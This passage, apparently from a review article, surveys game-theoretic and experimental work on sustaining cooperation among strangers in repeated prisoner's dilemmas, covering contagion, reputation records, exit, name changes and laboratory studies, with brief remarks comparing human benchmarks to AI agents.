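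*Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) solved the problem by making the punishment milder. After each round, all players see the same random number. If it is high enough, there is an amnesty and everyone goes back to cooperating. If r is the probability of no amnesty, the expected loss from starting a contagion depends only on δr. In the four-player game, the players can choose r so that δr is 0.686, where a player neither gains nor loses by defecting first. This means an amnesty after about 14% of rounds at δ = 0.8 and about 28% at δ = 0.95.

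The milder punishment works because each additional defector does less damage when others are already defecting, since some of the players it would cause to defect would have done so anyway. A victim knows that at least one other player is already defecting, so it loses less by spreading the contagion than the first defector lost by starting it. If the first defector's gain only equals its loss, the victim gains more than it loses by punishing. As Pei explains, this lets sufficiently patient players cooperate in any prisoner's dilemma with any finite number of players, however large the temptation to defect.

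Players who have no random number to observe can instead split the game into several separate games. With a δ of 0.99, four players could create thirty games by treating rounds 1, 31, 61 and so on as the first, rounds 2, 32, 62 and so on as the second, and continuing this pattern. A defection in one game has no effect on the other 29. Within each game, the next round is thirty rounds away, so players value it 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74, times as much as the current one. This brings the effective δ back into the range where contagion works among four players, and very patient players have less reason to slow the contagion down.

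Camera and Gioffré apply a similar idea to partnerships of a known length. Partners punish each other directly while they are together. A player who sees a defection in a given round of a partnership, such as the last, also defects in that round of every later partnership. Two players who both do this can still cooperate in their other rounds together. Only this community punishment can deter a defection in the last round, and because that round comes just once per partnership, longer partnerships require more patience. In the four-player game, the lowest δ at which this strategy works rises from 0.686 when partners change every round to 0.828 when they change every two rounds and 0.910 when they change every four.

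Under a harsher rule, players defect in every round once they have seen a defection. With two-round partnerships, this lowers the threshold to about 0.673, but the rule stops working when δ is above 0.75, because a player who has seen a defection would then rather cooperate with a new partner in the first round and cheat in the second. So at δ = 0.8, neither rule sustains cooperation in two-round partnerships, although contagion does when partners change every round. Some other strategy might do better, but longer partnerships don't necessarily make cooperation easier when everyone knows when the partnership will end.

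### Mistakes and permanent defectors

Under Kandori's strategy, a single accidental defection eventually ends cooperation for everyone. Suppose each player defects by accident in 1% of rounds. In a fixed pair, the first accident comes after about 50 rounds on average. Among 100 players, at least one defects by accident in 63% of rounds, and about nine rounds after the first accident almost everyone is defecting.

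Amnesties let the group recover, and Ellison concludes that his equilibrium withstands small amounts of noise and remains nearly efficient. However, slips must be rare across the whole group. For contagion to deter anyone among 100 players, δr must be at least about 0.89, so amnesties can come no more often than about once every nine rounds. If each player slips 1% of the time, someone will usually slip again within two rounds after an amnesty. Dividing the game into separate games confines each mistake to one of them, but that game never recovers, so cooperation still breaks down in the long run. Very patient players who rarely slip lose little from this breakdown.

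Players who always defect disrupt cooperation more than players who sometimes defect by mistake. After an amnesty, a permanent defector starts another contagion of defection, and the other players can't tell who the permanent defectors are or how many there are. A player who has met many defectors may decide that cooperating isn't worthwhile even after an amnesty.

Heller and Mohlin (2018), in *Observations on Cooperation*, think any large population will probably contain a few agents who don't respond to incentives as the theory assumes, for example because they misjudge what others will do or have unusual preferences. In their model, contagion equilibria fail when even a small fraction of agents stick to fixed behavior of this kind. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, go further and prove an "anti-folk theorem". Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is impossible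 under anonymous random matching if some players may be types who always take the same action and the uncertainty about their number is smooth in a technical sense.

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) suggest in *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* that a group might respond by splitting into smaller ones, though its members would then forgo some gains from trading with outsiders. Even if everyone can see who everyone else is, cooperation remains impossible in groups so large that the square root of their size far exceeds the expected number of rounds.

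### A folk theorem for strangers

Contagion suits the prisoner's dilemma because defecting always gains a point, whoever the partner is. In the trust game, a cheated investor who punishes the next business owner by holding back ends up with $6 instead of $10 if that owner would have shared. The investor therefore has little reason to spread the punishment while most owners are still honest.

Pei describes a way around this that Deb and González-Díaz published in 2019. Sellers choose between high and low effort, and buyers decide whether to trust them. The plan calls for sellers to make a high effort during a long first phase. A buyer who is cheated in this phase doesn't react until the second phase, when all sellers are supposed to make a low effort and buyers are supposed to trust them anyway. The cheated buyer then stops trusting anyone, which spares her the money she would lose by trusting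 a seller who makes a low effort. She also assumes that the cheating began in the first round and that many other buyers know about it by now, so holding back her own punishment would do little to preserve trust. If nobody cheated, sellers return to high effort after the second phase, and buyers continue to trust them forever. The plan works for patient players in a large enough community.

Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Anonymous Random Matching*, proved the general result that patient players who meet at random and never learn whom they are facing can sustain the usual wide range of payoffs. The only restriction on the stage game is full dimensionality, roughly Fudenberg and Maskin's condition that players' payoffs can vary independently. Some pairs may meet more often than others, and payoffs may differ between players. The players need no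 records, messages or shared random numbers. The result doesn't contradict the anti-folk theorem, because that theorem also assumes uncertainty about whether some players respond to incentives at all.

Rematching makes cooperation much more demanding, though it doesn't refute the folk theorem. Players have to be patient enough to care about a punishment that may take many rounds to reach them. They have to follow the same plan from the start, including when to punish and when to stop, without being able to discuss it. They also have to carry it out accurately, since others can't tell a mistake from the start of a collapse. Defecting against everyone is still an equilibrium, and it requires no such patience, coordination or accuracy.

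## Theory when agents can see records, leave or take a new name

Anonymous strangers need a lot of patience to cooperate, because punishment may take many rounds to reach a defector. If players can see a record of past behavior, a defector's next partner can punish it, even though the two have never met. How well this works depends on what the record contains and whether a defector can escape it.

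### The standing rule

The best-known way to use records gives every player a good or a bad label. Robert Sugden described the idea in a 1986 book, and Kandori analyzed it in the same 1992 paper as contagion. In the version that Heller and Mohlin summarize, the rule has three parts:

- Everyone starts with a good label.
- A player turns bad by defecting against a good partner, and in no other way.
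- Players cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones.

Suppose Ada defects against Ben while both have good labels. She gets 3 points instead of 2, and her label turns bad. In the next round she meets Cal, who sees her label and defects. Her best reply is to defect too, so she gets 1 point, and the same happens with every later partner. Cal keeps his good label because Ada's was already bad when he defected against her. Ben keeps his too, and everyone except Ada goes on cooperating with each other.

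Ada has gained one point and loses one in every later round, just as she would against a fixed partner who plays grim trigger. The rule therefore deters her if δ is at least 0.5, however many players there are, whereas contagion among 100 players requires a δ of about 0.89. Cal also has no reason to cooperate with Ada, since defecting against her earns him a point and doesn't reduce his later payoffs.

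A permanent bad label is a harsh penalty for a mistake, so many versions let players earn their good label back. For example, Ada might have to cooperate once with a good partner while that partner defects against her. She then gets 0 in that round instead of 2, which is still enough to deter her from defecting if δ is at least 0.5. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* reports that Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched systematically for labeling rules under which cooperation evolves despite errors, and found eight.

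The drawback is that these labels require a lot of information. To decide whether Cal should stay labelled good, someone must know that Ada was bad, which depends on whether Ben was good when she cheated him, and so on back through everyone's past partners. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020), in *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records*, argue that many groups are unlikely to have this information unless they keep central records or can physically mark bad players.

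### When punishers look like cheats

A first-order record is much easier to keep, because it shows only the player's own actions. In the strategy biologists call image scoring, each player defects if it sees that its partner defected in the previous round.

Now suppose Ada habitually defects, and Ben meets her in this round and Cal in the next. If Ben punishes Ada by defecting, he gets 1 point instead of 0. But Cal will then see a defection on Ben's record, with no sign that it was a punishment, and will defect against him. If Ben cooperates with Cal to restore his record, he gets 0 instead of 2, an expected loss of 1.6 points at δ = 0.8. That is more than the 1 point he gains by punishing Ada, so he does better to let her exploit him. If he punishes her anyway, Cal faces the same problem with Ben, because punishing him would put a defection on Cal's own record.

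The difficulty comes from the payoffs as well as the record. In this game, defecting gains a player one point whether its partner cooperates or defects, and under a first-order record it brings the same future penalty in both cases. If that penalty is more than one point, Ben won't defect even to punish a defector. If it is less, it doesn't deter cheating. At exactly one point, he is indifferent between cooperating and defecting, whoever his partner is.

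*Community enforcement when players observe partners' past play* (Takahashi, 2010) shows that players can build cooperation on this indifference. In our example with δ = 0.8, suppose players always cooperate with a partner who cooperated in the previous round, and cooperate 37.5% of the time with one who defected. A partner's cooperation always adds two points to a player's payoff. Defecting therefore lowers the player's expected payoff in the next round by 0.625 × 2 = 1.25 points, or by one point after allowing for the chance that the game ends. This loss equals the gain from defecting, so following the rule is a best response. If everyone starts by cooperating, cooperation continues.

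But indifferent players have little reason to look up a partner's record if doing so has even a tiny cost. Awaya (2014), in *Community enforcement with observation costs*, points out that Takahashi's result fails in that case. Awaya restores cooperation by letting the players send each other messages.

### Whether defecting gains more against a cooperator

Other prisoner's dilemmas allow a wider range of penalties that deter cheating but permit punishment. Let g be the gain from defecting against a cooperator and l the gain from defecting against a defector, in units where mutual cooperation is worth one point more than mutual defection. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, g and l are both 1. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, explains that the future penalty for a recorded defection must be more than g, so that players cooperate with cooperators, and less than l, so that they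 are willing to punish defectors. A penalty can meet both conditions only if g is less than l. If g is greater than l, permanent defection is the only equilibrium in which every player strictly prefers to follow its strategy.

Heller and Mohlin call a game offensive if g is greater than l and defensive if g is less than l. They reach a similar conclusion when each player sees a random sample of its partner's past actions. Because a few agents in their model never change their behavior, a record of defections is evidence that a partner may defect again. In an offensive game, players gain most by defecting against partners who are likely to cooperate, so they defect most against those with clean records. A habitual defector then does better than anyone who cooperates.

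In a defensive game, by contrast, players have more reason to defect against someone with a bad record. Suppose a cheated player gets −2 instead of 0, so that g is 1 and l is 3. Each player sees two of its partner's past actions, and the few committed agents choose at random. In Heller and Mohlin's equilibrium, the other players cooperate if they see no defections and defect if they see two. One in six of them also defects after seeing only one defection.

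A player who sees one defection can work out that its partner will defect with probability 1/6. Defecting therefore gains it 5/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 3 = 4/3 points on average. On average, two later partners will see this defection. Each will respond by defecting with probability 1/6, and the player loses four points each time that happens. The expected loss is also 4/3 points, so a player who sees one defection is willing to either cooperate or defect. If everyone punished a single defection, each defection would lead to about two more and cooperation would collapse, but if nobody did, players could cheat occasionally without consequences.

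Heller and Mohlin find that showing the partner's side of each past round helps cooperation only in some games, depending on a second comparison, between the cheat's gain and the victim's loss. They call a game mild if the gain is less than half the loss, and acute if it is more than half. The table shows when cooperation is possible in their model if players see at least two past rounds. The example payoffs are for cheating, mutual cooperation, mutual defection and being cheated, in that order.

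| Type of game | Example payoffs | Partner's actions only | Both players' actions | Partner's actions toward cooperators only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, defensive | 3, 2, 1, −2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mild, offensive | 2.6, 2, 1, 0.5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Acute, defensive | 4.5, 2, 1, −2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Acute, offensive | 3.5, 2, 1, 0 | No | No | Yes |

In the acute, defensive game, players can cooperate if they see only their partner's past actions, but not if they also see what others did to that partner. Deterring cheats in an acute game takes so much punishment that a player who defected against a cooperator was probably an ordinary player reacting to that partner's bad record. Mutual defection is then a worse sign than defecting against a cooperator, which gives players a reason to defect against those who punished defectors. Hiding how a player treated defectors solves this,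 because punishing defectors can no longer harm the player's record.

The game with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 lies on both boundaries, since g equals l and a cheat gains half of what its victim loses. Heller and Mohlin show that when g equals l, players who see only their partner's actions can still cooperate in equilibrium. However, none of these equilibria is evolutionarily stable, which would require it to withstand a small group switching together to another strategy. The theory therefore gives no firm prediction for first-order records in this game, and a small change in the payoffs could produce one for or against cooperation.

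### Records that summarize a whole history

Other models are more optimistic about records that include both players' actions. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, prove that such records can support any action that gives everyone more than their minimax payoff. Wolitzky's survey describes a simple way to do this. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player's record stays good as long as each of its past rounds ended in either mutual cooperation or mutual defection. Two players with good records cooperate, and all other pairs defect. A player who punishes a bad partner ends up in mutual defection and keeps its good record. (A player who gets cheated turns bad along with the cheat, which seems unfair, but nobody cheats in equilibrium.)

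The result also holds with small amounts of noise. It probably differs from Heller and Mohlin's result because the record covers a player's whole history and both partners see each other's records, so they know whether to cooperate or defect together. Heller and Mohlin's players each draw a private sample and can't tell what their partner has seen.

A full history helps less when it contains only the player's own actions. In *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records*, Clark and colleagues study a rule that counts a player's defections and treats the player's record as good until the count reaches a limit. The rule has to tolerate some defections because honest players punish others by defecting, which raises their own count.

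This limits how many players can remain in good standing. Suppose g is 0.5 and l is 2.5, and a player who would lose its good record by defecting once more meets a partner with a bad record. By cooperating, the player would lose 2.5 points but keep its good record. If a share μ of the population has good records, it can then expect μ/(1 − μ) rounds of mutual cooperation before it meets another bad partner, each worth one point more than mutual defection. It is willing to punish the current partner by defecting only if those rounds would add no more than 2.5 points in total, so at most 71% of players can have good records.

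Clark and colleagues show that rules of this kind can reach that share when players live long and errors are rare, but only if g is less than l/(1 + l). The rules fail in the game with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 because g is 1 and l/(1 + l) is 0.5.

More detailed records can also do harm in lending. Wolitzky describes a model by Bhaskar and Thomas in which lenders see a borrower's recent history, say the last ten loans. If a borrower defaulted exactly ten loans ago, the default is about to disappear from the record, so lenders have no reason to refuse the borrower a new loan. A default ten loans ago therefore no longer matters. The same argument then applies to a default nine loans ago, and so on, until the records deter nobody. Lending can survive if lenders learn only whether the borrower defaulted in the last ten loans, because they can't tell which defaults are about to disappear.

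All these models assume that the records are accurate, but people may have reasons to misreport. Wolitzky cites a study by Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels of eBay, where buyers and sellers used to rate each other. In transactions from 2006 and 2007, sellers often rated buyers shortly after buyers rated them, especially when both ratings were negative. A cheated buyer might therefore stay silent for fear of retaliation. In 2008, eBay switched to rating only sellers, so sellers could no longer leave negative ratings in return.

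### Leaving a partner

First-order records work much better if players can refuse to play. Suppose refusing gives both players a payoff between those of mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Nobody would refuse a partner they expected to cooperate, so observers don't need to know whether a refusal was justified. Wolitzky reports that this option to refuse is enough to restore a folk theorem with first-order records.

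Without records, though, the ability to leave helps players who cheat. Suppose players can end a partnership after any round and immediately get a new partner who knows nothing about them. If everyone else cooperates from the first round, a player who cheats and leaves after every round gets 3 points a round instead of 2. Full cooperation is therefore not an equilibrium, however patient the players are.

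The usual solution is to make new partnerships less attractive than old ones. For example, new partners can defect for the first T rounds and then cooperate for as long as they stay together, with any departure from this plan ending the partnership. A player who cheats an established partner then loses as much as it would from a T-round punishment by a fixed partner, so at δ = 0.8 one opening round isn't enough to deter cheating but two are. A threat to punish a fixed partner doesn't reduce payoffs if everyone cooperates, but here every new pair has to go through the opening phase. At δ = 0.8, two opening rounds lower a player's expected total from 10 points to 8.2, compared with 5 for permanent defection. At δ = 0.99, two rounds are still enough, and they lower the total by only about 2 points out of 200.

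Economists have found several ways to reduce this loss. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara showed in 2009 that players can do better if some wait T rounds before cooperating and others wait only T − 1. Partners can also exchange gifts at the start, as Carmichael and MacLeod suggested in 1997. At δ = 0.8, giving up 1.25 points each on gifts is enough to deter cheating, while two rounds of defection would lose each player 1.8 points. But the gift must be nearly worthless to the person who receives it, as in the standard example of wedding rings, or a cheat could recover the loss from the next partner's gift.

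Ghosh and Ray found in 1996 that permanent defectors can make an opening phase unnecessary, because a player who has found a cooperator has good reason to stay when many of the available partners are defectors. With δ at 0.9 and payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, immediate cooperation is an equilibrium if between two-thirds and five-sixths of available partners always defect. Players do better by cheating if there are fewer defectors, since they can easily find another cooperator, and if there are more, a new partner is too likely to defect for cooperation to be worth the risk. These shares refer only to players looking for a partner, among whom defectors are usually more common than in the whole population because they keep losing their partners.

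### Planning the opening phase

Games with more than two actions let partners build up cooperation gradually. *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts* (Berker and Conitzer, 2024) studies how to find the best sequence of actions for partners to agree on. If either partner deviates, both restart the sequence with someone new. In one example, players can defect (D), cooperate partly (C1) or cooperate fully (C2).

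| | D | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **D** | 4, 4 | 11, 0 | 14, 0 |
| **C1** | 0, 11 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **C2** | 0, 14 | 0, 0 | 8, 8 |

Suppose everyone plays D in the first round, C1 in the second and C2 in every later round, earning 4, then 5, then 8 per round. Nobody gains by deviating in the first round. A player who defects in the second round gets 11 and then has to start again, so doing this repeatedly earns an average of (4 + 11)/2 = 7.5 per round. Repeatedly defecting in the third round earns an average of (4 + 5 + 14)/3, or about 7.7. Both averages are less than 8, so sufficiently patient players stick to the plan.

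A shorter opening phase wouldn't deter cheating. If partners went straight from D to C2, a player could defect in every second round and average (4 + 14)/2 = 9 points, more than the 8 from full cooperation. If they started with C1, the player could defect every round and get 11. Longer opening phases would deter cheating, but they postpone full cooperation for no benefit. Berker and Conitzer call the sacrifice in the opening rounds "hazing". For very patient players, the total sacrifice before any round must exceed the most a cheat could gain in that round over full cooperation. In the plan above, each partner has given up 4 + 3 = 7 points before the third round, which is more than the 14 − 8 = 6 a cheat could gain.

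Berker and Conitzer prove that finding the plan that gives up the least payoff is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that solves every case efficiently. The problem resembles choosing coins of fixed values to reach a total as cheaply as possible. But it is hard only when the payoffs are very large numbers, and Berker and Conitzer's algorithms run quickly in practice.

*Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker, 2025) allows partners to play different roles. Different roles can raise payoffs, because taking turns is sometimes better than acting alike, but they can also make the opening phase unfair. In one of the paper's games, full cooperation gives each player 99, and the opening that reduces payoffs least is a single round that gives one partner 5 and the other 50.

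Players may also want to leave when nobody has cheated. If partners agree to take turns receiving the better payoff, the player who receives it first can leave straight afterwards and receive it first again with someone else. Fleischmann and colleagues therefore require that neither player can gain at any point by starting again with a new partner. They prove that finding the plan that gives up the least payoff is again NP-hard, but give an algorithm that is practical for moderate payoffs when the plan leads to the highest possible combined payoff.

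### Taking a new name

Records also help little if a player who cheats can discard them. On many online platforms, a user with a bad reputation can close an account and open another. Punishment then can't leave a player worse off than a newcomer, because the player would start again under a new name. If newcomers start in good standing, a player can use a new name each round, cheat every time and avoid punishment.

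Newcomers must therefore do worse than established players. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a player who cheats gains one point and can start again under a new name in the next round, so at δ = 0.8 the new name must lower its payoff by at least 1.25 points. In Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick's 2001 solution, which Wolitzky describes as "dues paying", newcomers always cooperate, while established players sometimes defect against them. If newcomers always met established players in their first round, a 62.5% chance of defection would be enough to deter cheating, since each defection lowers the newcomer's payoff by two points.

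This is less wasteful than an opening phase in which both partners defect, because the established player gains one of the two points that the newcomer loses. It is possible because players still have records, so an established player whose partner disappears keeps its good record. In the model without records, nobody can tell an abandoned partner from a cheat.

Honest newcomers still face dues because other players can't tell them from cheats who have changed their names. Friedman and Resnick show that if players sometimes make mistakes, free new names cap what players can earn, however patient they are. Payoffs under a system of dues come close to that cap. If each player could have only one lasting name, newcomers could start in good standing and the standing rule could deter cheating without dues.

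## Experiments with people who keep or change partners

Economists have tested these theories mainly on students, who play prisoner's dilemmas on computers for small amounts of money. A random draw after each round decides whether the game continues. When a game ends, each student usually starts another with someone new, even in experiments on fixed partners. In this respect, the students are much like AI agents that train with varied partners.

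### Random and known endings

In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2005) tested whether people respond to the chance of future rounds or only to the length of a game. In half of the sessions, a four-sided die determined when each game ended. The chance of another round, δ, was 0, 1/2 or 3/4, so games lasted one, two or four rounds on average. In the other half, games lasted exactly one, two or four rounds. The 390 students never met the same person in two games, and their choices in one game couldn't influence anyone they would meet later.

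The table gives the percentage of students who cooperated in each round of the longest games, leaving out the first three games, when they were still learning.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ending, δ = 3/4 | 46 | 41 | 39 | 35 |
| Exactly four rounds | 35 | 22 | 19 | 11 |

About 10% of students cooperated in single-round games. Those who knew that the fourth round was the last treated it much like a single-round game, while those who might have had a fifth round cooperated three times as often in that round. About a third cooperated at the start of the four-round game, although the argument from a known last round predicts that nobody will.

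Dal Bó also used two payoff tables to test the folk theorem's threshold. In the first, mutual cooperation earned 65 points, mutual defection 35 and cheating 100, so cooperation is an equilibrium only if δ is at least 0.54. In the second, the payoffs were 75, 45 and 100, which lowers the threshold to 0.45. With δ at 0.5, both players cooperated in 3% of rounds in the first game and 19% in the second. In single rounds, mutual cooperation was slightly rarer in the second game, so its payoffs alone don't explain the difference. As the theory predicts, cooperation was more common when it was an equilibrium, although most pairs didn't cooperate even then.

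A random ending may matter less in other dilemmas. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) describes a public goods experiment by Lugovskyy and colleagues in which people contributed no more when the ending was random than when they knew which round was last. However, contributions fell more steeply when people knew the last round.

### The effect of experience

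Early experiments found only a weak effect of δ. In 1978, Roth and Murnighan had people play one game for each value of δ against a programmed opponent. Raising δ from about 0.1 to about 0.9 increased first-round cooperation from 19% to 36%.

Dal Bó and Fréchette think the effect was small because the participants had no chance to learn. They pooled 15 later papers in which people played several games with a different fixed partner in each, covering 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. They then estimated how first-round cooperation depends on the payoffs, δ and experience. Applying their estimates to payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 gives these percentages:

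| | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single round | 40 | 17 | 7 |
| Fixed partner, δ = 0.8 | 54 | 54 | 61 |

The second row describes the prisoner's dilemma in the main experiments of Tewolde and colleagues. Repetition raises cooperation by only 14 percentage points in the first game but by 54 in the fifteenth, mostly because people learn to defect in single rounds. (The figures for the fifteenth game are less certain, since fewer than half of the participants played that many.)

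The best column to compare a machine with depends on how much practice the machine has had. A language model that plays one game with fixed weights has had no practice in the experiment, so the first column is the closest match. A reinforcement learner that has trained over many games is more like an experienced participant. Since 40% of newcomers cooperate even in a single round, a language model that matches their cooperation rate in a repeated game may not be responding to the threat of punishment.

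### The risk of cooperating with a stranger

Experience doesn't always lead people to cooperate, even when cooperation is an equilibrium. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011), Dal Bó and Fréchette had each person play between 23 and 77 games. Cooperation fell to low levels when it wasn't an equilibrium, but a 2007 version of the paper reported that experience didn't reliably increase it when it was. In the pooled data, 14% of people cooperated in the first round of their seventh game when cooperation wasn't an equilibrium, compared with 49% when it was.

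One reason is that cooperating is risky when you don't know your partner's strategy. The folk theorem's threshold for the prisoner's dilemma depends on g, the gain from cheating a cooperator, but not on l, the loss from cooperating with a defector. Players can ignore l only if they are sure that their partner uses grim trigger.

To measure this risk, Dal Bó and Fréchette use the same choice between grim trigger and always defecting as in the earlier example, but allow for any payoffs. Let p be the probability that the partner uses grim trigger rather than always defecting, and rescale the payoffs so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0. Grim trigger then earns p/(1 − δ) − (1 − p)l on average, and always defecting earns p(1 + g). The two are equal when

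p = (1 − δ)l/[1 − (1 − δ)(1 + g − l)].

If the player thinks grim trigger is less likely than this, it does better by defecting. Economists call this value the size of the basin of attraction of always defecting, because it measures the range of beliefs for which defecting is best. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the formula reduces to the earlier threshold of (1 − δ)/δ, which is 25% at δ = 0.8.

The table compares this required confidence with what people did in the first round of their seventh game. The payoffs are for cheating, mutual cooperation, mutual defection and being cheated, rescaled so that the games can be compared.

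| Payoffs | δ | Confidence required | People who cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33, 2, 1, 0.67 | 0.875 | 5% | 86% |
| 4.57, 2, 1, −0.86 | 0.95 | 10% | 60% |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0.9 | 11% | 70% |
| 3.17, 2, 1, 0.17 | 0.8 | 23% | 44% |

The last row is the closest human comparison for the game Tewolde and colleagues use, though it comes from only 36 people. Its 44% is somewhat below the 54% that the pooled estimates imply, so a reasonable human benchmark is around half.

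A large l can discourage people from cooperating even when the temptation to cheat is ordinary. In one experiment with δ at 0.75, the rescaled payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and −7. Cooperation was an equilibrium, but a player needed to be 80% confident that their partner would cooperate, and very few people cooperated.

Dal Bó and Fréchette find that when the required confidence is above 50%, people cooperate about as rarely as in a single round, even where the folk theorem allows cooperation. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, δ must therefore exceed two-thirds, not just one-half, before repetition helps much. Cooperation is high only when the required confidence is well below 50%. A related measure, the distance between δ and the value at which the required confidence is 50%, predicts behavior about equally well, and the existing experiments can't show which is better.

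People's beliefs also depend on which partners they happened to have before. In the pooled data, people were 12 percentage points more likely to start by cooperating if their previous partner had done so, even though they were usually playing with someone new. They were also more likely to cooperate after a long game than after a short one. Changing partners between games can therefore spread either trust or distrust through a group, although each new partner can punish a defection.

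### How people punish

People with fixed partners mostly use simple strategies. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that always defecting, grim trigger and tit-for-tat together account for most behavior in 15 of the 17 experimental conditions for which researchers have estimated strategies. Few people cooperate unconditionally, so those who cooperate usually retaliate if their partner defects, although a tit-for-tat player may do better by continuing to cooperate.

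Mistakes make people more patient with their partners. In an experiment by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, the computer reversed each choice with a probability of one in eight, and both players saw only the choices after any reversals. Strategies that wait before punishing or later return to cooperation accounted for 74% of behavior, compared with 47% without errors. This is sensible because grim trigger ends cooperation after the first accident.

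Fixed partners can cooperate even when they have different information about each other's choices. Aoyagi and colleagues gave people reports of their partner's choices that were wrong 10% of the time. When both players could see both reports, 73% cooperated in the first round of later games. When each player saw only the report about the other, 61% cooperated, close to the 65% who did when players saw the actual choices.

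### New partners every round

Rematching reduces cooperation much more. *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction* (Duffy and Ochs, 2008) used payoffs of 30, 20, 10 and 0 cents, ten times the usual 3, 2, 1 and 0, with δ at 0.9. Some groups of 14 students played each game in fixed pairs. Others formed new random pairs every round and learned nothing about their partners' past behavior.

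| Percentage who cooperated | First round of first game | First half of session | Second half of session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pairs | 48 | 46 | 63 |
| New partner every round | 43 | 11 | 5 |

The two groups behaved similarly at first, but moved in opposite directions with experience. People in fixed pairs also got new partners after each game, so the difference comes from changing partners within a game, which takes away victims' chance to punish.

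Duffy and Ochs then switched some groups between fixed pairs and rematching partway through a session. Students who had learned to cooperate in fixed pairs stopped almost at once when rematching began, and cooperation soon fell close to zero. Groups that had been defecting under rematching cooperated much more as soon as they had fixed partners. The students evidently did not carry their earlier behavior into the new arrangement as a habit.

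In theory, the strangers could have sustained cooperation through contagion, which Duffy and Ochs calculate is an equilibrium in their game for every even group size up to 30. But groups of six cooperated no more than groups of 14, so the students' failure to cooperate can't be explained by impatience or by groups too large for contagion to deter defection.

A better explanation is that many people will always defect. In three more sessions, Duffy and Ochs asked students how many of the other 13 would have to cooperate in a single round before they would cooperate too. In each session, between 21% and 50% said they would never cooperate. The rest needed eight cooperators on average. When these groups then played repeated games with random partners, only about 4% of choices were cooperative. Many students were willing to cooperate if enough others did, but too few did for them to start.

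Suppose a quarter of people always defect. In a fixed pair, the chance of having a partner who doesn't is 75%. In a group whose members change partners, the chance that none of the other members always defects is 42% with four members, 24% with six and 2% with 14. A permanent defector spoils only one relationship when partners are fixed, but can cause defection to spread through the whole group when they change.

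This explanation may not carry over to AI agents. If a group's agents are all copies of one model, they may all be willing to cooperate or all defect, so the proportion of defectors among people is a poor guide to how they will behave. A group of different models is more like a group of people in this respect.

### Small groups of strangers

Camera and Casari obtained much more cooperation from strangers. They put students in groups of four, formed new random pairs every round and set δ at 0.95, so that games lasted 20 rounds on average. After each game, the students moved to a new group of people they hadn't played with. Camera and Casari found that the students cooperated at high rates, which rose with experience, even when they saw only their current partner's choice and didn't know who that partner was. Dal Bó and Fréchette looked only at first rounds and describe the rate as stable from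 game to game and somewhat higher than they would expect even from fixed pairs.

The two experiments differ in several ways that favor Camera and Casari's strangers:

| | Duffy and Ochs, groups of six | Camera and Casari, groups of four |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs on the same scale | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 2.33, 2, 1, 0.67 |
| δ in the experiment | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Lowest δ at which contagion deters defection | 0.74 | 0.44 |
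| Expected loss from starting contagion | 5.5 points | 17.4 points |
| Expected cooperation in a single round, seventh game | 17% | 28% |

A defector's expected loss was larger in the smaller, longer-lasting groups. It is measured in points, where one point is the difference between the payoffs from mutual cooperation and mutual defection in one round. But the last row shows that Camera and Casari's payoffs also encourage cooperation when there are no future rounds, because a player gains little by cheating and loses little by being cheated.

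Group size probably accounts for some of the gap. When Camera and Casari ran groups of 14, cooperation was lower and closer to what people do in single rounds, although those data cover only one game. We can't tell how much the payoffs, δ and group size each contribute, because no experiment described here changes them one at a time.

Much of the cooperation among strangers may have come from people who would have cooperated even without contagion, so a high rate doesn't show that contagion sustained it. According to Dal Bó and Fréchette, a later analysis by Camera and colleagues found that 34% of strategies were unconditional cooperation, which doesn't deter anyone from cheating. Another 34% were grim trigger or tit-for-tat.

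### Records and names

Duffy and Ochs also tested whether information about a new partner's past could make up for changing partners. In some sessions with groups of 14, students saw what their new partner had done in the previous round (a first-order record). Cooperation stayed below 20% and wasn't significantly higher than without records. Theory doesn't firmly predict the effect of such records in this game.

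Other students saw the average payoff that their partner and the partner's opponent had earned in the previous round. An average of 20 cents meant that both had cooperated, 10 that both had defected, and 15 that only one had cooperated. Wolitzky's simple rule for good and bad records uses the same distinctions, but over a player's whole history. Seeing this average raised cooperation significantly, but again to less than 20%, far below the level in fixed pairs.

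Knowing who did what seems to help cooperation more. Camera and Casari gave some groups of four a full history of everyone's choices, with or without the players' identities. Cooperation was higher by the last game when people could identify one another, but an anonymous history made little difference. In another version, people could pay 5 points to take 10 from their current partner after seeing that partner's choice. This option also increased cooperation significantly, perhaps because victims no longer had to wait to meet the same person again by chance or punish innocent people.

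The groups with named players allow a comparison between direct and indirect reciprocity. Dal Bó and Fréchette looked at how often people cooperated in the second round, depending on what their current partner had done in the first.

| Partner's choice in round 1 | Toward you | Toward someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 96% | 89% |
| Defected | 40% | 62% |

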